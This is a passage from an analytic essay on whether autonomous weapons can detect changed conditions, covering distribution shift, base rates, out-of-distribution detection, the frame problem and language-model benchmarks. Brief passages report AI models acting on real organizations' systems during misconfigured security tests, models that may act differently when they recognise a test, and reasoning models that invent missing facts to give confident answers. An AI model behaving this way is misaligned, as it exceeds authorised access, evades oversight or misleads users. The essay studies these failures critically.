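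Broad training also leaves large differences in performance between sites. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a foundation model that can classify more than 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps without any local training. The model scored above 90 percent at 161 sites but between 50 and 80 percent at 162 others, even though the researchers gave it the list of species to expect at each site.

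Models built without a foundation model still perform worse when conditions change. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) describes a network trained only on the WILDS camera-trap images, which reached 93 percent accuracy on its training images. On the scale WILDS uses for this task, it scored 29 on new images from familiar sites and about 10 on new images from unfamiliar ones. Without further training, CLIP also scores poorly on WILDS camera-trap and satellite images, but *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that fine-tuning improves its scores substantially.

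Large models that answer questions about pictures still use shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about real photographs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept those where a misleading cue had caused the error, which covered 124 kinds of cue. The best of 15 models answered 37.1 percent of the questions correctly. Low scores were likely because the questions were chosen from another model's failures, and newer models may do better. Training on artificial examples of misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, apparently because the models learned to use more of the picture. Size may also help a little. *Chimera* (2025) found that larger models relied slightly less on shortcuts, though these were in the wording of questions, not the backgrounds of pictures.

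Critics are right to worry about new appearances. Broad training has narrowed the performance gap, and training against shortcuts may narrow it further, but results still differ widely from place to place. This variation supports the recommendation in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* to repeat parts of a weapon's testing whenever an army deploys it in a new operational environment. Retesting is practical when a unit moves to a new front and can spare a week, but harder when the environment changes during a drone's flight.

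### When the share of targets changes

A change in the base rate can make a weapon's results much worse even if its classifier's error rates stay the same. For example, a classifier might detect 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flag 1 percent of civilian ones. The table shows the results when this classifier examines 20,000 vehicles in each of two areas, assuming every military vehicle is a lawful target.

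| | Half are military | 1 in 200 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 10,000 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| Military vehicles selected | 9,500 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles selected | 100 | 199 |
| Share of selections that are right | 99% | 32% |

If a classifier selects 95% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones, and a fraction b of all vehicles are military, then the share of its selections that are military is 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.01(1 − b)). When fewer than about 1 vehicle in 96 is military, most of the vehicles it selects are civilian.

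Each civilian driver faces the same 1 percent risk of selection in both areas, and the number of civilian vehicles selected only doubles. But the military return falls sharply. In the first area, the army hits one civilian vehicle for every 95 military ones. In the second, it hits about two civilian vehicles for every military one. A commander who accepted the first ratio would have no reason to accept the second, but the weapon would go on attacking as before.

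Engineers could make the classifier stricter. Suppose 1 vehicle in 200 is military, and the classifier must still detect 95 percent of them. For 99 percent of the vehicles it flags to be military, it could wrongly flag only about 1 civilian vehicle in 21,000. By the rule of three, testers would need to run it on some 62,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm to confirm that rate. If the classifier cannot meet that limit, it will have to miss more military vehicles. Either way, someone has to know that the share of military vehicles has fallen, which is hard to tell from the images because each truck looks just like trucks in the training data.

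Base rates can change a good deal in about a month, at least among animals. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's pictures into intervals of roughly 30 days or more. They measured how much each species' share of the pictures changed from one interval to the next, then added up the changes, ignoring their signs. The total is 0 if the mix of species stays the same and 2 if entirely different species appear. Two cameras they use as examples averaged 0.12 and 0.77, so at the second, about 39 percent of the mix changed between intervals on average. Armies and refugees can presumably change the mix of people in an area faster than that.

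### An enemy who studies the weapon

Soldiers, unlike animals, change their habits to defeat a classifier. Camouflage mostly makes a weapon miss real targets, which is a military failure but leaves civilians no worse off. Decoys waste its ammunition and endanger anyone who lives nearby. Civilians are in the most danger when an enemy moves troops and supplies in ordinary trucks. If military and civilian trucks look alike, the weapon must either let both pass or attack both, and adjusting its classifier will not help it tell them apart.

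In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre tells a story about altered behaviour that he heard from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers had spent six days teaching a robot to detect people while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they parked it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a distance and touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised in branches stripped from a fir tree.

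This anecdote involves one robot with a week's training, so it cannot show how a modern system with far more data would perform. But it illustrates how little an opponent needs to know. The Marines had no access to the software and only had to guess that it had learned what walking people look like, then avoid looking that way.

Other attacks require more skill. The 2017 Just Security article noted that false inputs can fool a neural network even when the attacker knows nothing about its internal logic, and that people may be unable to see anything wrong. No effective defence was known at the time. An adversary could also tamper with the training data before the weapon first flies.

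Deception has limits. Soldiers can't somersault while moving supplies to the front, and a trick stops working once engineers add it to the training data. The outcome then depends on how quickly each side can respond. In the traffic circle, the engineers could have filmed the somersaults and retrained the robot by the next morning. If a drone operates on its own for a month, the enemy has several weeks to watch what it attacks and what it ignores, while its makers can't learn from its performance or update it.

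### Whether war destroys the data that AI needs

The political scientist Jon Lindsay has a more general reason to doubt that AI will work well in battle. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Texas National Security Review, winter 2023–24), he argues that AI succeeds in business because stable institutions keep consistent records, make the future resemble the past, and settle what counts as a good result. War tends to destroy that stability. An army's targets move and try to mislead it, unlike a delivery company's customers, who have fixed addresses and want their parcels to arrive.

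Colijn and Podar similarly argue that the longer a conflict continues, the more it changes the environment that an individual weapon learned from. Lindsay describes a more fundamental problem, which would remain even if engineers had plenty of pictures, because they would still need people to agree on what the pictures mean and which results to aim for.

A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that war also produces data. Many of the drones that Ukraine launches every day send back video of terrain, weather and enemy methods that engineers could not film in peacetime. If engineers retrain the software every few weeks, it only has to handle changes since the last update.

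Jeon and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to this reply, using pictures of animals. At each of 20 camera sites, they retrained BioCLIP 2 after every interval on all the labelled pictures so far, then tested it on the next interval. With ordinary retraining, the model averaged 53.2 percent accuracy, compared with 75.8 percent without retraining, and it did worse at all 20 sites. Some species had appeared in only a few pictures and others in thousands, so the retrained model favoured the common ones. The next interval also differed from those before it.

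Retraining became worthwhile when the researchers adjusted only a small part of the model and corrected for the imbalance between species, which raised the average to 82.2 percent. A model that also learned from later intervals, which would be impossible in real use, reached 90.4 percent. The researchers attribute the remaining gap mainly to changes from one interval to the next. At eight sites with more than a year of pictures, a model that stopped learning after the first quarter of the intervals did slightly worse on the rest than one with no local training, but a model that learned from three-quarters of them did clearly better.

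This supports a qualified version of the reply. Fresh data can repair much of the damage from a shift if engineers have enough of it, use it carefully and have correct labels, as Jeon and colleagues did for every picture. Drone video shows that a truck burned, but it may not show who was inside. If engineers label every destroyed truck "military", they will train the next version to repeat the last one's mistakes.

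Retraining is most useful for weapons that return to base or stay in contact, because their makers can collect the data they record and update their software. Lindsay's objection applies more strongly to the month-long mission. Other drones may gather excellent data, but a drone without a radio link cannot receive the update and will keep choosing targets with the software it had at launch.

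## Testing whether a system notices that conditions have changed

A drone without a radio link cannot receive an update, but it may still be safe to use if it notices that conditions have changed and stops attacking. According to premise 2, machines are poor at this. The argument depends on that claim, because if a weapon reliably held its fire outside its operating conditions, frequent changes would make it less useful but no more dangerous.

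Since about 2016, deep learning researchers have studied a version of this problem called out-of-distribution detection, or flagging inputs unlike those in a system's training data. Engineers could add such a detector to a weapon's classifier so that the weapon holds fire when the detector flags an image.

### How a detector works

Suppose a drone's classifier labels each vehicle "tank" or "truck". To build a detector for changed conditions, engineers first need a score for how familiar each image is. They usually base this score on the classifier's confidence, the image's distance from the training data, or an estimate of how likely the image is.

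To measure confidence, they use numbers that the classifier already produces. It computes a value z for each label and converts these values into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(truck) = e^z(truck) / (e^z(truck) + e^z(tank))

If a classifier's raw outputs for an image are 6 for "truck" and 1 for "tank", the probability of "truck" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹), or about 99.3 percent. The score is the higher of the two probabilities, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar image.

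To measure distance, engineers use an earlier stage of the network, which reduces the image to a list of numbers called features. They locate the features of the training tanks and the training trucks, then measure how far the new image's features are from the nearer group. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), where f is the new image's features, μ is the group's average and Σ describes how features vary within the group. A difference counts for more if the group's members rarely differ in that way.

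To get a likelihood score, engineers train a second network, a generative model, on the same images to estimate how probable any given image is. A low estimate marks the image as unfamiliar.

Engineers then choose a threshold by running the detector on familiar images kept out of training. They often pick the score that 95 percent of those images exceed. In flight, the drone flags every image that scores lower. This setting also flags 1 familiar image in 20, so a drone that examined 20,000 vehicles would raise about 1,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let more unfamiliar images through.

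To grade the detector, testers also need a collection of foreign images, which come from outside the training distribution. One grade is the share of foreign images that the detector accepts as familiar at the 95 percent setting. Another, the AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random foreign one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Both grades apply only to the foreign images the testers chose, so a detector that is good at flagging photographs of fabric may still fail to flag ambulances.

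### Why the scores mislead

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different source. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which of its labels to choose. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a classifier with two labels cannot indicate that neither fits. It could label an ambulance with a truck's cab and wheels "truck" with 99.3 percent confidence.

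Li and colleagues tested detectors that use confidence and similar scores on 14 image classifiers. At the 95 percent setting, the detectors passed more than 60 percent of foreign images on average. They also wrongly flagged familiar photographs that show several objects, which get low confidence because more than one label fits. The detectors could barely tell these photographs from foreign images, with an AUROC of around 0.6.

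A distance score fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it pictures of dogs. The distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features almost entirely overlapped. Similarly, a network trained only to tell tanks from trucks may not have learned any features that distinguish an ambulance from either.

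Many researchers expected likelihood to work better, because a generative model learns what the training images are like as a whole. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of image they had trained on. One model averaged 3.464 bits per dimension for new photographs of animals and vehicles and 2.389 for house numbers, where lower means more likely. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing.

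A biased coin shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most likely sequence is 1,000 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. But anyone who saw 1,000 heads would suspect a different coin, since this one nearly always gives about 600. For one class of model, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the average and spread of the pixel values. The house-number images vary less, so they lie close to the centre of what the model has learned, like the run of heads.

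Improving the generative model does not necessarily make it better at detecting foreign readings. Li and colleagues describe a case in which familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign readings follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings rates values near 0 as most likely, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, rates readings as less likely the further right they lie, and its AUROC approaches 0.92, the highest possible in this case. But engineers would choose that model only if they already knew that the foreign readings lay to the right.

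Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies.

| Remedy | What they found |
|---|---|
| Combine confidence with distance | No consistent improvement |
| Train the classifier to be unsure about sample foreign images | Better detection on most tests, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 percent |
| Add an "anything else" label | With cups and skyscrapers as examples, the network flagged bottles and cans but could not reliably flag hamsters and mice |
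| Estimate how unsure the model is of its own parameters | Detection got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew |
| Use larger models with broader training | Better detection, but some foreign images remained inseparable from familiar ones even in the largest model |

Some of these failures reflect a conflict between making a classifier ignore changes in conditions and detecting those changes. A tank covered in snow is still a tank, so engineers train the classifier to give the same output with or without snow. If they succeed, that output gives a detector little evidence of the snow. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to decide whether a system should cope with a change or flag it. A weapon's developers would need to know beforehand which changes are harmless, and the camera-trap experiments suggest that they would have to test many changes to find out.

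### What researchers have proved about detection

A better method might avoid these mistakes. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what any method could achieve. It calls detection learnable if some procedure, given more and more familiar examples and no foreign ones, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in every situation under consideration. The paper proves that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and foreign inputs can overlap, meaning that the same image could come from either source.

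Suppose, for example, that enemy soldiers drive grey vans that appear in a drone's training images, and a local rescue service starts using identical ones. A detector makes the fewest errors by treating every grey van as familiar if 1 in 10 belongs to the rescue service, but by flagging every one as unfamiliar if 9 in 10 do. The training images are the same in both cases, so no procedure that relies on them alone can give the best result in both.

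Fang and colleagues proved that even when familiar and foreign images don't overlap, detection is not learnable under some common conditions, such as when a model has limited capacity but the range of possible inputs is unlimited. Any finite set of training images is compatible with many boundaries between familiar and foreign. But they found cases in which detection is learnable, including some where the foreign images clearly differ from the familiar ones in subject and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

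*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that this theory is too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks. The paper uses a looser definition of learnability, under which the number of examples a detector needs may vary from one situation to another without a fixed upper limit. Detection then becomes learnable if a minimum distance always separates familiar inputs from foreign ones. Without that distance, a lack of overlap between the two is not enough by itself, but detection is still learnable if either kind is also spread smoothly enough.

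These results suggest that some changes are easier to detect than others. A drone trained in the desert might well flag a snowy mountain pass, which looks nothing like its training images. Distinguishing a civilian truck from an army truck of the same model is much harder, and if the two look identical, no method can do it from the image alone.

### When a familiar image means something new

A drone can also leave its operating conditions while every image it receives looks familiar. If a ceasefire begins at noon, a tank looks the same at 12:01 as it did at 11:59, so any score that depends only on the image stays the same too. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not flag the tank, and the drone would attack. Browne and Bailey include compliance with ceasefires and no-strike zones among the things a loitering munition must get right, and they propose testing for it with a range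 of scenarios before deployment. But a weapon can comply with a ceasefire only if it has some way to receive information about it.

A system can detect some changes only from many images. The classifier from the base-rate example selects 95 percent of military vehicles and 1 percent of civilian ones. If b is the share of vehicles that are military, the share it selects is q = 0.95b + 0.01(1 − b), so b = (q − 0.01)/0.94. A drone could therefore estimate b by counting its selections. If it selects 294 of 20,000 vehicles, q is 1.47 percent and b is 0.5 percent, or 1 vehicle in 200. The drone could then hold its fire because too few of the vehicles are lawful targets.

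This method works only while the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose it snows and the classifier starts to select 3 percent of civilian vehicles. It would then select about 692 of the 20,000 vehicles, and the drone would estimate the military share at 2.6 percent, about five times the true figure. Several things often change at once in war, so the counts would be hard to interpret.

A ceasefire or a change in who owns a truck may not affect the counts. To notice either change, the drone needs information that its classifier does not supply. A radio message could provide it, but the drone on the month-long mission has no link to its operator. The drone might detect indirect signs, such as an end to gunfire or soldiers from both sides standing in the open, but its software would have to interpret them.

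### What a weapon should do when the alarm goes off

Suppose engineers nevertheless build a monitor that catches 90 percent of the changes that matter, including changes in meaning. If five such changes occur during a mission and the monitor catches or misses each one independently, it catches all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. In the other 41 percent of missions, the drone keeps attacking after at least one change that should have stopped it. If the monitor instead tends to catch all the changes in a mission or miss them all, its chance of catching all five is higher, up to 90 percent, but its failures are worse because it tends to miss several changes at once.

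Suppose the monitor also has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each hour. A 30-day mission lasts 720 hours, so the monitor would average 7.2 false alarms per mission. The chance of a mission without any is 0.99⁷²⁰, or about 1 in 1,400. The monitor would average 4.5 correct alarms per mission, so most alarms would be false. A supervisor could look at the video to judge whether each alarm was correct, but a fully autonomous weapon has no supervisor.

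A weapon could end its mission at the first alarm. This is the safest rule for a drone that hunts vehicles, because a drone that has returned to base can't harm bystanders. But false alarms alone would end the average mission after about 100 hours, or four days. An enemy could also learn what triggers the monitor and use it to send drones back. For a weapon that protects people, such as a missile interceptor, stopping could lead to deaths.

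The drone could instead hold its fire for 12 hours after each alarm and then resume. False alarms would then keep it from firing for about 86 hours, or 12 percent of the month. But if the alarm was correct, the ceasefire may still be in force when the 12 hours end. To resume safely, the drone would have to detect that the old conditions had returned, which is as hard as detecting that they had changed.

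Engineers can't solve this by adjusting the threshold, because a less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more changes. The monitor must catch about 99 percent of individual changes to catch all five in 95 percent of missions. Its false-alarm rate must also fall to about 0.1 percent per hour to give an even chance of a month without false alarms. By the rule of three, testers would need to run about 300 realistic changes without a miss to show that the monitor catches 99 percent, and each trial would require a whole change of circumstances, not just another picture.

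Defenders of autonomous weapons could accept four-day missions, which would deal with false alarms but not missed changes. Cheap drones that return whenever their monitors signal a possible change might still be worth having, and an army could send replacements. This may be a sensible way to use weapons with imperfect monitors, but it gives up the long missions in question.

### Whether language models hold back

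Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take in orders, reports and often images together, so they might recognize changes that a detector of unfamiliar images would miss. A weapon that used such a model would also need the model to hold back when it lacked information.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models decline to answer when they should. For example, if a user says that a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight, a good response asks for the weight. The researchers tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions mixed with answerable ones. Some questions rested on false premises, left out key facts or concerned events after the model's training. A smaller AI model judged whether each response declined to answer, and it was correct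 on 88 percent of a sample that people had checked.

The results ranged from nearly perfect on questions whose answers nobody knows to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, declined to answer 24 percent less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. When a mathematics problem lacked key facts, the reasoning models often made them up. They expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their answers, yet still finished with a definite answer.

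*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have an internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Because this apparent signal does not make them stop, they do not notice in the sense that premise 2 uses. This failure may be easier to fix than the lack of any signal. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to decline more often just by describing, in their standing instructions, when they should not answer. They doubt that this gives models the ability to reason about uncertainty, and they suggest adding unanswerable problems to training.

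The models Kirichenko and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. But developers still have to train for this skill deliberately. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct final answers during training biases models towards giving definite ones. A weapon rewarded only for destroying targets could develop the same bias.

A weapon could also hold fire whenever its confidence fell below some level. This requires the system to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kirichenko and colleagues cite evidence that larger models, given a suitable prompt, are better calibrated when estimating whether their answers are correct, and that further training can improve the calibration of the confidence models express in words. They also cite several studies in which this improvement carried over poorly to new settings.

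Calibration depends on the operating conditions. In the base-rate example, 99 percent of the classifier's selections were right where half the vehicles were military, but only 32 percent were right where 1 in 200 vehicles was military. If the same software stated a confidence of 99 percent in both areas, it would be well calibrated in the first and far too confident in the second. A rule to attack only above 95 percent confidence would allow every attack in the second area, including the mistaken ones.

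Models are better at recognizing whether they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This is some evidence that machines can tell what situation they are in, but it could also make weapons harder to test, because software that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use.

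In 2026, AI models in misconfigured security tests acted on the computer systems of real organizations. A model could do this because it mistakes a real system for part of the test, or because it recognizes that the system is real and continues anyway. Better detection would help only in the first case.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well a player handles unfamiliar conditions. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

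The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, it divides the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the model used, then squares the result. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1 percent. Using fewer actions than the person earns no extra credit.

The best score at launch was 0.37 percent, or 0.50 percent in a revision the following month. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels and turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg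 Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and learning efficiently.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that controls a model's tools and memory. The standard harness let Astra carry forward notes that it chose to keep, while the other preserved more of its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent when the harness discarded its reasoning after each action and 38.3 percent when OpenAI's own software kept that reasoning and summarized older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard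 got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A system also needs memory to notice change, because it must retain something about earlier conditions to recognize that they are different now.

Some of the progress may be specific to this kind of game. Opus 5's developers built it after the format became public, and it gained far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor. An earlier Anthropic model scored 97.1 percent on a known game with the help of software people had written for it, then 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. These results call for some caution, but they do not account for a rise from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent in six months. Anyone who defends premise 2 by claiming that machines cannot adapt to new environments is relying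 on outdated evidence.

Premise 2 is about noticing that conditions have changed, but the games mostly test what a system does afterwards. A player who receives no instructions has every reason to explore from the first move, whereas the drone starts its mission with a classifier that has worked well and has to recognize when to stop relying on it. A player can also try an action to see what happens, and loses only points if the guess is bad. A drone cannot fire at a truck to find out who is inside, and if it attacks the wrong one, it may not even receive feedback that would reveal the mistake. The models with these scores also normally run in data centres, which a drone without a radio link cannot reach.

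Researchers could adapt such games to test this directly by letting a model master a game, then changing one rule without warning in half of the runs. They would count how many moves the model made before it stopped relying on the old rule, and how often it wrongly detected a change when there was none. In some runs, the screen should look the same while a message elsewhere changes which moves are allowed, as a ceasefire changes which attacks are allowed. For a weapon, the most important result would be how many attacks it made after the change before it stopped.

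## Comparing machines with people at recognising context

Under Premise 2, machines are poor at noticing changes in conditions. Their performance should be compared with that of people, who do the job now and have failures of their own. A weapon that often misses such changes might still miss fewer than a soldier would. The oldest explanation of why machines should do worse also dates from a time when programmers wrote every rule by hand.

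### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found a difficulty in describing actions in mathematical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with an object that someone paints blue and then moves into the garden. A program with one rule for painting and one for moving can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add rules about what each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that could mean nearly 100,000 extra rules.

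Logicians have largely solved this technical problem by having a program assume that nothing changes unless it has evidence otherwise. Philosophers borrowed its name for the wider problem of how a reasoner decides which facts matter to a situation without checking them all. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced this wider problem with three imaginary robots.

The first robot, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon. R1 has this in its memory, but it pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its planned actions. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, labels each implication relevant or irrelevant,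 and its bomb explodes while it is still listing the irrelevant ones.

A list of relevant facts written in advance would not help the robots, because relevance depends on the situation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It matters that the cup can now hold tea if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Mattresses on the roof of a truck are likewise of little relevance to a drone in peacetime but highly relevant when people are fleeing a town. A programmer could add a rule about mattresses for days when people are fleeing, but the drone would then need a way to recognise such a day. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts, because a machine needs some wider context to tell which features identify the present one.

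Some philosophers doubt that the wider problem has much to do with the original frame problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the broader objections to computer models of the mind "merely superficially related" to it. Whatever the difficulty is called, a weapon still has to pick out the facts that bear on an attack.

### Two arguments from context against autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed fitting weapons with an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (Klincewicz, 2015) likens the governor to a long IF–THEN statement that lets the weapon fire only if the evidence meets every condition. Klincewicz objects that something must first work out which evidence is relevant. In one of Arkin's examples, a drone finds an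 enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The example supplies these facts already picked out and labelled, but in a real town the drone would have to select them from everything its sensors record.

According to Klincewicz, a weapon that cannot do this may sit idle like R1D1 while it examines every possible consequence of an attack, or it may stop early and act rashly like R1, in which case it might kill civilians. He writes that soldiers "at least know when to stop thinking".

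Klincewicz thinks future systems may solve the frame problem approximately, but only with enormously complex software. Complex software has many bugs, which hackers can use to take control of a weapon. An army could cut the weapon's communications to keep hackers out, but he thinks that would limit it to fairly stable and predictable settings, such as a desert or open water. His final argument against these weapons is therefore that they could be hacked, and he uses the frame problem to show why their software would have to be so complex.

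The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for a UN meeting of experts, that military rules always need interpretation on the spot. The law requires soldiers to spare civilians, but the Geneva Convention relies on common sense to identify them, and a later protocol defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant. Programmers could not turn either into an algorithm for recognising civilians. This vagueness is useful for people because it lets one general rule cover situations that its drafters never imagined. But a machine's designers, she argues, must specify unambiguously when each action is allowed.

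Suchman draws on the software engineer David Parnas, who criticised plans for an American missile shield in the 1980s. Parnas distinguished a program that meets its specification from one that can detect whether the specification fits the conditions in which it is running. Suchman concludes that recognising lawful human targets is at best an unsolved problem for machines, and she thinks it is unsolvable.

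Both arguments apply better to hand-written rules than to today's AI. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text instead of following a list of conditions that someone wrote. Klincewicz leaves machine learning aside in a footnote. Suchman says in a footnote that learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats, but that doesn't seem like much of a restriction now that a model can read a field report. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, last revised in 2016, says only that the frame problem arguably arises for neural networks as well. Researchers can now test whether it does.

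### Driving to the car wash

In February 2026 people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but most models recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) calls this a clean modern example of the frame problem, because the model has to recognise that the car's location matters even though the question leaves it out.

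A model can give the correct answer without recognising the context. It might say "drive" because it understands about the car, or because it tends to recommend driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations with 100 pairs of everyday choices. The two versions of each choice differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, so that a hidden obstacle applies in only one. A model that recognises the obstacle should change its answer. The researchers measured how often a model chose the action suited to the obstacle when the obstacle was present, then subtracted how often it chose that action when the obstacle was absent. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the obstacle scores 0.

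| | Chose that action with the obstacle | Chose it without the obstacle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Rounding explains small mismatches between the columns. Nine of the ten models scored below the people and one scored slightly above. The human score is inflated because the researchers kept only the pairs on which most of their human raters agreed. The best models usually picked out an unstated fact that mattered, without R1D1's endless deductions. Suchman's statement that there was no evidence of progress is out of date, at least for errands.

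In a less reassuring experiment, the team varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The right answer is to drive at any distance. But in every model, the preference for walking faded smoothly as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Six models switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh always preferred driving, but it showed little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The need for the car influenced the models' answers but did not decide them. A weapon that treated a ceasefire this way might spare a doubtful target but still fire at an unmistakable tank.

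Models can also have the relevant fact and fail to use it, as R1 did. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 tasks that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the flaw and declined in 54.8 percent of cases. The researchers had selected tasks that made a model fail, so this figure does not measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. GLM-5.1 went ahead with the task in 86 percent of the cases where it recognised the flaw. Models could often supply the missing fact when asked about it outside the task.

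Better instructions help, but not reliably. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that a prompt with a fixed structure for reasoning raised one model's success on the car-wash question from 0 to 85 percent. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same technique scored 100 percent in a ten-line prompt but between 0 and 30 percent in a 60-line one. A weapon's standing orders would be much longer than ten lines. Li and colleagues found that one prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden obstacle but did not make it better at recognising when the obstacle was absent.

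Learned models mostly avoid the paralysis of R1D1 and R2D1 but still show some of R1's rashness, though newer models may do better than the ones tested. The questions are also easy, because they are about errands that people everywhere run and nobody is trying to mislead the model.

### How people recognise a situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard decisions. He found that they recognised a fire as a familiar kind, thought of an action that usually works, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. He had expected the commanders to compare options, but they seldom did.

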